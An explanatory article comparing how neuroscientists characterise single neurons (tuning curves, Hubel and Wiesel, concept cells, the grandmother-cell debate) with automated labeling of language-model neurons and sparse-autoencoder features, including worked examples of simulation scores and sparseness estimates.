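# What neuroscience's struggles with neuron selectivity imply for automated neuron labeling

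## What do a tuning curve and a neuron label each describe?

Automated neuron labeling describes the parts of an artificial neural network in ordinary language. The network consists of many small components, called neurons, each of which produces a number when the network processes an input. To label a neuron, researchers collect inputs for which its number is high and give them to a language model, which writes a short phrase describing what those inputs have in common. This phrase is the label, though many papers call it an explanation.

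Neuroscientists worked in much this way long before language models could help. They present inputs to an animal, record one cell and summarize what excites it, and they have had decades to learn how such summaries mislead. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers on artificial networks now face difficulties that neuroscientists know well, and that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a system computes. How much of the neuroscientists' experience applies to artificial networks depends partly on what a summary of a single unit describes, and the two fields' summaries are less alike than they look.

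### A cell that prefers vertical

A brain neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The classic example of a cell summarised by what it responds to comes from V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from V1 of anaesthetized cats with fine tungsten electrodes while shining spots and slits of light on the animals' retinas. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large one. It responded strongly to a narrow upright slit, but not to the same slit turned horizontal.

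Hubel and Wiesel explained the cell's preference for an upright slit by using small lights to map its receptive field, the patch of retina that affected it. They found a long strip where light excited the cell, flanked by regions where light inhibited it. An upright slit excites the cell because it fills the strip and misses the flanks, whereas a flat slit crosses a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks, so the excitation and inhibition cancel. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the work to 303 cells. In those with a narrow central strip, turning the slit more than 5 to 10 degrees from the preferred orientation usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

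Researchers normally record such a preference as a tuning curve, which Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For orientation the curve is a hump. The simulation study *Understanding multivariate brain activity* uses this formula, which is consistent with measurements from primate V1:

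rate(s) = 1 + 19 × exp(2 × (cos(2(s − φ)) − 1))

Here s is the stimulus orientation and φ is the cell's preferred orientation. The cell fires 20 spikes per second at its preferred orientation, about 11.6 at 22.5 degrees away, 3.6 at 45 degrees, and 1.3 at 90 degrees, which is close to its resting rate.

Selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to some inputs and not to others, depends on the shape of the tuning curve. *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1* (Ringach, Shapley and Hawken, 2002) measured it in two ways in 308 monkey cells. Half-bandwidth is the distance from the preferred angle at which the response has dropped to about 71 percent of its peak, and the median was 23.5 degrees. Circular variance takes in the whole curve and runs from 0, for a cell that fires at only one angle, to 1, for a cell that fires equally at all angles. The median was 0.61, which Ringach and colleagues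 call not very selective. (The formula above gives roughly 18 degrees and 0.40, so it describes a cell somewhat more selective than the typical one.) Some cells with similar half-bandwidths had very different circular variances, because some kept firing at every angle while others fell nearly silent away from the peak, yet the label "vertical cell" would fit both kinds equally well.

Neuroscientists still usually name a cell after the peak of its tuning curve, a habit Butts and Goldman question. The curve is flat at the peak, so turning the stimulus slightly barely changes the firing rate there, but changes it a lot on the slopes. Butts and Goldman calculated how much information a cell's responses carry about each stimulus. For a model neuron with little random variation in its firing, the best-encoded orientations lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. When they made the variation four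 times as large, the best-encoded orientation moved to the peak itself, because only very high firing rates still stood out from the noise. A V1 neuron with an average firing rate was noisy enough for its peak to be best encoded, so the usual name suits it. For a V1 neuron with three times that rate, orientations on the slopes were encoded slightly better than the one at the peak.

The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed the most ambitious interpretation of single-cell recordings in 1972, calling it a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He held that perception corresponds to the activity of a fairly small selection of high-level neurons. Each represents a pattern of events about as complex as those a word represents, and a higher firing rate means greater certainty that the pattern is present. The "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron for one familiar person, is an extreme version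 of this idea. If Barlow was right, a word or short phrase is the right length for describing a neuron. Labeling a language model's neurons one at a time relies on a similar assumption.

### Years between 2000 and 2003

An artificial neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. That function typically turns negative sums into zero or a number close to it. The output is the neuron's activation, the counterpart of a firing rate. Neurons that do this in parallel form a layer, and their activations feed into later layers.

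Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "magenta" into "mag" and "enta". Each neuron produces one number, called an activation, per token, so a recording of a neuron consists of a text and the activation for each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a much larger model, write labels from such recordings. They scored each label by how well a model could predict the activations from the label alone.

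*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines when a neuron label is correct. It treats a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings, which includes "2001" and "the year before 2002" but not "pizza" or "$5.75". The label is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero for every string in the set and for no string outside it. Even a label this plain has to be interpreted before anyone can test it, because English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues include both years.

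A tuning curve gives a neuron's firing rate at each measured point along an axis the experimenter chose. It leaves out everything off that axis, so a plot of firing against orientation contains no information about colour. A label has no axis and is meant to cover all possible text, but it doesn't include activation values. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, doesn't show whether the neuron is more active for 2001 than for 2003, or whether 1999 produces a little activation or none. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is the name "vertical cell", which summarises a curve that has already been measured.

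### Units with more than one meaning

A short label also implies that the unit responds to one kind of thing. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. Huang and colleagues list some cases that suggest this. For example, a neuron labeled "color-related words" also became active during a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery. Regular responses to both colours and bakeries would show that the neuron is polysemantic, but a single response to a bakery sentence does not, especially since Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, however faint.

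One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons could represent three subjects (years, fruit and courtrooms) if each subject produced its own pattern of activations across the two neurons. For simplicity, this example allows activations to be negative.

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.87 | 0.5 |
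| Fruit | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Courtrooms | 0 | −1 |

The patterns can be drawn as arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures how much "years" is present by multiplying each neuron's current activation by the matching number in the years pattern and adding the two products. When the text concerns only years, the result is 1. When it concerns only fruit or only courtrooms, the result is −0.5, which causes no confusion if the later layer discards negative numbers. When years and fruit occur together, the result for each is 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. When all three occur together, the patterns cancel and every result is 0. The scheme therefore works as long as the subjects rarely occur together.

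Neuron 2 in this layer is polysemantic. Its activation is 0.5 for both years and fruit, so simple labels fit the directions but not this neuron.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Applied to the toy layer, it would ideally learn the three patterns in the table and rewrite the pair (0.87, 0.5) as "one part years, no fruit, no courtrooms". Each learned direction is called a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one strength per token, so researchers can label it the same way, and "unit" covers both. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and their patterns aren't known in advance, so how well the method works on them has to be tested.

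### Responding, representing, using

Someone who attaches "years between 2000 and 2003" to a unit could mean any of three things.

They could mean only that the unit responds to those years, in that its activation goes up when they appear. Hubel and Wiesel established this kind of claim for orientation using slits of light. They were cautious about going further, suggesting in 1959 that the arrangement of receptive fields "may play a part in perception of movement."

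They could mean that the unit represents those years, so that its activity stands for the years themselves and not for something that happens to accompany them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the difference with apples. If an experimenter looks for a neural response to ripeness using a variety that is green when unripe and red when ripe, a response to colour will look the same as a response to ripeness. The experimenter can tell them apart by using a variety that can be green when ripe.

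Pohl and colleagues also split the evidence for representation into quantities that one can, at least in principle, measure. Write s for the property of interest and r for the response. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and I(s;r) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

- sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes
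- specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that the property accounts for

A hypothetical test has eight equally likely inputs: a year in the right range, a price and six other words. A neuron that switches on only for the year and the price has a sensitivity to years of about 0.54 and a specificity of about 0.36. With the label "years or prices", both values rise to 1. More generally, Pohl and colleagues point out that a response sensitive to several properties is specific only to their combination. They also require invariance, which means that once the property of interest is fixed, the response should not depend on anything else. A unit that represents the year 2001 should respond to it equally in a recipe and in a court report.

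The last possibility is that the network uses the unit to process years. A unit can respond reliably to something without affecting what the network does. Pohl and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain area that picks up stray activity from a neighbouring one. Its activity would carry information about an apple's ripeness, and could even predict whether a person will eat the apple, but it would have no part in the decision. To show that the network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activity and observe what happens to the output. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that preferred one direction of motion, and found that reports of the perceived motion shifted towards that direction.

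Huang and colleagues describe an equivalent for language models. They give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2001 is", replace one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the year is, say, 2003, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2002 to 2004.

Some researchers don't separate representing from using. Pohl and colleagues don't count a response as a representation if nothing downstream uses it. In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) likewise require a characteristic effect on behavior as well as a correlation, and a purpose that the behavior serves. But the tests are different, and a unit can pass one and fail another, so it is worth being precise about which claim an experiment supports.

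### What each field can record

One large advantage of studying artificial networks is that researchers can record every neuron. OpenAI released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, whereas Hubel and Wiesel based their 1959 account on 45 of the several hundred cells they recorded, observing each for between two and nine hours. They warned that the sample was small and that their electrodes may have biased it, since they could have missed small cells and cells that stay quiet without a stimulus. The much larger survey by Ringach and colleagues left out cells with weak visual responses, so its medians describe the cells that responded well to gratings, not V1 as a whole.

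Researchers studying a trained network can also repeat a run. With fixed weights, the network gives the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding, so they can change one activation and attribute any difference in the output to that change. They can't do this with an animal's brain, where a neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears. This variation is why a tuning curve plots an average. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists stimulus contrast, recent stimuli and the animal's own movement among the things that alter the curve itself. Even with a network, though, researchers can't run all possible text, so the label for a fully recorded neuron still depends on the sample they chose.

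## How are labels written and scored by simulation?

Researchers labeled the units of image networks automatically before they tried it with language models. The oldest approach was to look through the images that activated a unit most, which, according to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* (2024), can give very good descriptions but takes a lot of work. In 2017 Bau and colleagues automated the work with Network Dissection. It compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people have already labeled, such as "dog" or "grass", and uses the best match as the unit's label, so the label has to come from a fixed list. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes free text instead. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, it looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the activating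 regions, meaning the one whose probability those regions raise by the largest factor. It can therefore choose "striped fur" over "an animal", which also fits many other regions.

OpenAI brought free-text labels to language models in 2023 and added the test of predicting a neuron's activations from its label.

### From excerpts to a label

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers of 6,400. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first steps. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the researchers picked the five excerpts containing the highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it, and wrote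 a short label. A model in this role is called the explainer.

Neurons have different maximum activations, so the first step is to put their activations on a common scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) follows OpenAI's procedure with small changes and rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron's highest activation is 4, for example, an activation of 2 becomes 5. The rescaled values show the explainer which tokens activate the neuron most, but not how strong its activations are compared with those of other neurons.

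### Predicting the activations

A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of the numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one, rather than the simulator's most likely answer (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If the simulator gives 8 a probability of 70 percent and 6 a probability of 30 percent, the predicted activation is 7.4.

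Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI scored each label on ten new excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a random sample this small will probably contain no high activations unless the unit is active unusually often. The top excerpts are included so that there are high activations to predict. Including random excerpts lowers the scores of labels that are too broad, because a simulator given the label "common English words" will predict high activations almost everywhere.

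Labels are usually scored on text in which high activations are far more common than in ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues, like OpenAI before them, found that scores were much lower on random excerpts alone. They consider random excerpts the better test in principle, provided the sample is large enough.

### A score worked out by hand

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations and the predicted ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's code uses, which pools the tokens from all the excerpts into one list:

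r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is a token's real activation, p is its predicted activation, ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, and Σ is the sum over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Scores can also be negative. Cunningham and colleagues list the label "actions performed by a subject or object" with a score of −0.11.

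Suppose an invented neuron has the label "years between 2000 and 2003", and the text is "She opened a bakery in 2001 and another in 2003", where each word counts as one token. The simulator predicts an activation of 10 for both years and 0 for everything else. The neuron's actual activation is higher for 2001 than for 2003, and the neuron is also somewhat active for "bakery".

| Token | a | p | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
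|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| opened | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| a | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| bakery | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2001 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| another | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2003 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Both averages are 2. The products add up to 120, the squares of the fourth column add up to 112, and the squares of the fifth column add up to 160. The score is 120 / √(112 × 160), or about 0.90.

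That is a high score for a label that misses the bakery response. If "bakery" had activated the neuron as strongly as 2001 did, the score would have been 0.66. Chen shows that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged, so the score would still be 0.90 if the simulator had predicted 5 for both years instead of 10. The score therefore measures whether the simulator predicts the right pattern, and it doesn't fall when the predictions are consistently too low.

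### What OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. Because the score is a correlation, its square gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions can account for, which is 64 percent at a score of 0.8 and about 2 percent at 0.151.

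OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. The researchers also found ways to raise the scores, including using a more capable explainer and having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, then revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

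A label might score well by giving the simulator clues that mean nothing to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked this and found that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

A low score is harder to interpret. The explainer may have missed a simple pattern, the simulator may have failed to apply a good label, or no short label may describe the neuron well. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might be highly polysemantic, or might represent a single concept that people don't have a word for.

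OpenAI also acknowledged that even a high-scoring label describes only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that is active on full stops, for instance, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences. The labels don't describe the mechanism that produces the activations either, so OpenAI warned that a high-scoring label could do very badly on text unlike the text used to test it. The procedure also took a lot of computing power.

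### Detection and fuzzing

The amount of compute required became a bigger problem when researchers began training sparse autoencoders, which can produce millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that use less compute and measure only whether a feature is active, not how active it is. They argue that this loses little information, because each feature is inactive in almost all text and most of the variation in its activations is between zero and nonzero values.

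In detection, a language model called the scorer is given the label and a few passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The scorer should classify a passage about the Patriots' tight end as activating and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* as not activating. It doesn't have to identify which token is responsible.

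Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether they fit the label. With the same label, the correct output is yes if "tight end" is marked and no if the word "about" is marked in a sentence on football coaches. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context that must surround them can therefore score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

EleutherAI, the research group behind both tests, builds the detection set for each feature from 50 passages that activate it, spanning the whole range from weak to strong activation, and 20 random passages that don't. For fuzzing, it originally used 70 activating passages and marked the wrong tokens in 20 of them. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, has a version called *eleuther_fuzz* that instead marks random tokens in passages that don't activate the feature. Two fuzzing scores may therefore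 come from rather different tests.

The usual summary of both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected)

A scorer that always says yes gets 0.5, regardless of how many cases are true. To show why both kinds of error should count, EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every true case but also many false ones, while "stop after don't" excludes the false cases but misses some true ones. EleutherAI argues that simulation scores the broad label too generously.

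The average of the two accuracies correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores, so the cheaper tests broadly agree with simulation but cannot always replace it. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. Chen has since found that the position of the marks can reveal the answers to some fuzzing tests.

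Another option is to have a language model write new text that fits the label and then measure how strongly the unit responds to it. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method of this kind that its developers applied to both brain scans and the language model BERT. For the brain, each unit was a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. The voxel labels scored much lower than those for BERT's early layers, but about the same as those for its middle layers.

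### Better explainers and simulators

The first improvements were to the explainer's instructions. Lee and colleagues noticed that putting a number after every token made the text hard to follow and about four times as long. When they instead showed GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The change made no significant difference with GPT-4 as the explainer, so clearer instructions seem to matter most when the explainer is weak.

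Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, went further and trained both models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons. They had GPT-4o-mini write up to 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, scored them all by simulation and trained the explainer on the highest-scoring labels. The trained explainer then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, and they kept the best. Candidates for the same neuron can get very different scores. For one neuron, a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01.

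Scoring so many candidates required a faster simulator, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. On 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three labels per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the ones it was scoring. When the researchers switched to a larger simulator that had not been trained this way, the automatic labels still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

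A simulation score therefore depends on both the label and the simulator. In Chen's comparison, which used OpenAI's original labels and excerpts for 400 neurons, the average score was 0.160 with GPT-4 as the simulator, 0.125 with an open 8-billion-parameter model and 0.197 with a commercial model called Jev. The simulator, the labeled model and the test texts all changed between OpenAI's score of 0.151 and Choi and colleagues' 0.61, so the rise doesn't by itself show a fourfold improvement in labels. Choi and colleagues also caution that a trained simulator can learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people.

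Unlike GPT-2's neurons, those in newer models multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues label the two ends separately. In one neuron they show, the most positive activations come from texts mentioning the east coast or the eastern Sierra, and the most negative come from texts about the Pacific Northwest. Even two labels may not be enough, because each of the two numbers can be positive or negative, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A label for the positive end may cover two different cases, since two negative numbers also give a positive activation.

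*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes the example texts. Li and colleagues insert a feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a token, and train the explainer to respond with a label. To label features of Llama-3.1-8B, they used a copy of the same model as the explainer. On features it had not seen in training, its labels had an average simulation score of 0.451, against 0.433 for the existing labels on Neuronpedia. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored only 0.337, so the explainer had learned more than to look up labels. Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 0.406 as the explainer. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

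Others have changed the form of the label or how the explainer works. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free text with a small structured language and find that the resulting labels are just as accurate, but shorter and more consistent. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a polysemantic neuron's activating texts into groups and labels each group separately. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) finds features, labels them and generates test cases for the labels, 24 by default.

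Simulation is now also used for image networks. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, as the simulator, and found that labels from earlier vision methods performed poorly. *LINE* (2026), which revises its labels over several rounds, uses the same test.

### Why use it?

The first argument for the method is that it can label every neuron in a model. Labeling every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost Choi and colleagues about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Their human expert needed around 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that rate labeling each one once would take about 27,500 hours. With a complete set of labels, a researcher can search them instead of deciding in advance which few hundred neurons are worth looking at.

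Labels can also be tested by having a simulator use them to predict a neuron's activation on every token of a new text. The name "vertical cell" doesn't predict a firing rate for the next image. Most of OpenAI's labels failed this test, but anyone using them can discard those with low scores. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose between candidate labels without a person reading them.

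Labels with low scores can still carry information about their neurons. When Chen gave Jev labels from the wrong neurons for the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, its average score dropped from 0.197 to 0.017.

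## Has neuroscience found neurons that stand for one thing?

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic units", neurons that each respond to only one kind of thing, as a short label for a neuron implies. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more elaborate patterns, and Konorski supposed that this progression continues until single cells respond to a face, a hand or a place. Konorski also drew on the effects of brain damage, according to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002). For example, some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise faces, which suggested to him that the cells for one category lie close together.

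The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his MIT students around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he has lost the idea of his own. He remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

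Even in the joke, thousands of cells stand for one person. Gross defines a grandmother cell as one that responds only to a single specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, but accepts that a brain may have many cells with the same response. The alternative is what psychologists call a distributed representation, in which one cell responds to white hair, another to wrinkles and another to several old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies the grandmother.

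In the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski thought they confirmed his idea. But even the most selective face cells usually fired for a variety of faces, if more weakly. Despite his neuron doctrine, Barlow didn't believe in grandmother cells. He thought a few neurons were behind each percept, and he called them cardinal cells.

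### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The most famous candidates for grandmother cells come from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in these patients' brains for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record single neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

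Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers identified the pictures that had excited a neuron, and a few hours later they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in them. They counted a response only if it contained at least two spikes and exceeded the neuron's average resting activity by five standard deviations of that activity.

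One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session. It fired about five spikes for each of the seven and almost none at rest. But the other 80 included pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so the neuron didn't respond to everything the label "Jennifer Aniston" covers. The label would therefore be incorrect under the definition Huang and colleagues use for artificial neurons.

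A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to her written name. It didn't respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. A recording from a third patient showed responses to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. In each case, the name of the person or building covers all the responses, which no description of the shapes or colours in the pictures could do.

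Neurons like these are now called concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, 343 of them single neurons and the rest small clusters whose spikes they couldn't separate. They found that 132 of these units responded to at least one picture, but only 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. Eight responded to both a person's picture and the person's name.

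Eight of the 51 also responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were clusters, which may have contained two neurons that each responded to a different thing. The clearest evidence that one neuron can respond to two things therefore comes from only two neurons.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Besides the double responses, they pointed out that half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a person can recognise. They also thought they would have been unlikely to find an effective picture so quickly if each neuron responded to only one thing.

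### How many things does one neuron respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) quantified this last point in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They define a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of the things a person knows that make the neuron respond. A grandmother cell responds to only one of the U things a person knows, so its sparseness is 1/U. A neuron in a fully distributed representation responds to half of them, so its sparseness is 1/2.

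Suppose a neuron responds to s out of S pictures. If every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a after the experiment:

density(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways of choosing s pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most probable value of a is 1 percent. If someone knows 10,000 things, such a neuron would respond to 100 of them. Waydo and colleagues then extended the method to whole recording sessions to include the neurons that never responded.

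Waydo and colleagues applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Using the same strict criterion for a response as in 2005, they estimated that a neuron responds to 0.54 percent of stimuli on average. With a looser criterion of three standard deviations above rest, the estimate was 1.2 percent. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, 0.54 percent means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at that rate a typical picture would activate about 5 million.

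How could a neuron that responds to 100 things look as if it responds to one? An average session had 88 pictures. Once a neuron has responded to one of them, the probability that it responds to none of the other 87 is:

(1 − 0.0054)^87 = 0.9946^87 ≈ 0.62

Such a neuron would therefore look exclusive more often than not. Researchers would need to show about 550 other pictures, each of something different, to reduce that probability to 5 percent. The follow-up sessions in 2005 were an even weaker test, because most of their pictures were repeated views of about 14 people or objects. With only 13 alternatives, the neuron would have a 93 percent chance of responding to none of them.

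The same problem affects labels for artificial units. If a unit also responds, more weakly, to something that occurs in 0.54 percent of excerpts, there is a 97 percent chance that none of the five random excerpts in OpenAI's scoring test will contain it. The label could then score well without mentioning it. But OpenAI had far more recordings to check than the neuroscientists did, and the weaker response would appear in about 324 of its 60,000 excerpts.

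### Is the average misleading?

The estimate of 50 to 150 things per neuron depends on strong assumptions. Waydo and colleagues treated every response as all or nothing, assumed that pictures and neurons were independent of one another, and gave all neurons the same sparseness, meaning the share of things a neuron responds to. They also assumed that every recorded neuron helps to represent objects. If some do something else, the estimate is too low. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raised the estimated sparseness from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

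Other biases push the estimate up. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues note that a recording site in the rat hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, of which researchers typically identify one to five. The pictures also showed people and places the patients knew well, which may excite more neurons than unfamiliar ones do. Waydo and colleagues therefore call their result an upper bound.

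How many things a neuron responds to also depends on what the neurons are for. They might signal that something is recent or familiar, and would then represent perhaps a few hundred things at a time instead of tens of thousands. At 0.54 percent, a neuron would respond to about one thing in 200.

The assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness looks the most doubtful. At a sparseness of 0.54 percent, about 16 neurons should respond to at least one picture in an average session, and about 18 pictures should produce a response. The actual averages were about 8 neurons and 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues considered the overall agreement very good, but half the expected number of neurons accounted for nearly all the expected pictures. This suggests that some neurons respond to several things while many others respond to hardly any.

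In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin reanalysed the 2005 data, assuming two populations of neurons. In their analysis, less than 5 percent of the detected cells belong to a distributed representation, and the others respond so rarely that each could stand for a single thing. Together, these rarely responding cells could cover 100,000 categories or more. An average of 50 to 150 things per neuron therefore doesn't rule out grandmother cells. But this doesn't show that they exist, and most of the candidates are neurons that no one has seen respond to anything.

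### The argument over definitions

By this time most neuroscientists had rejected grandmother cells. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that they had done so too soon. He told *Discover* (2009) that a neuron responding to only one face in a hundred was striking, because he would expect each neuron in a distributed network to respond to most or all of them. He also argued that a grandmother cell can respond less strongly to other things, because what matters is whether it "codes for more than one thing". In a well-known model of reading, for example, the word "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and weakly activates the unit for "blue".

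James McClelland, who helped create that reading model, replied with David Plaut in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010). They complain that Bowers never defines "codes for", and suggest he means that the knowledge needed to recognise something is stored in the connections of a single unit. The reading model works this way, since deleting the unit for "time" stops the model treating "time" as a word. But the recordings Bowers cites as evidence show which stimuli excite a neuron, not where the knowledge is stored.

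Lettvin's fictional surgeon used a better test, removing the cells to see what the patient could no longer do. The nearest real evidence comes from people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that these people can generally still perceive pictures normally. This doesn't support the idea that people use concept cells to recognise what they see, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the cells matter for memory instead.

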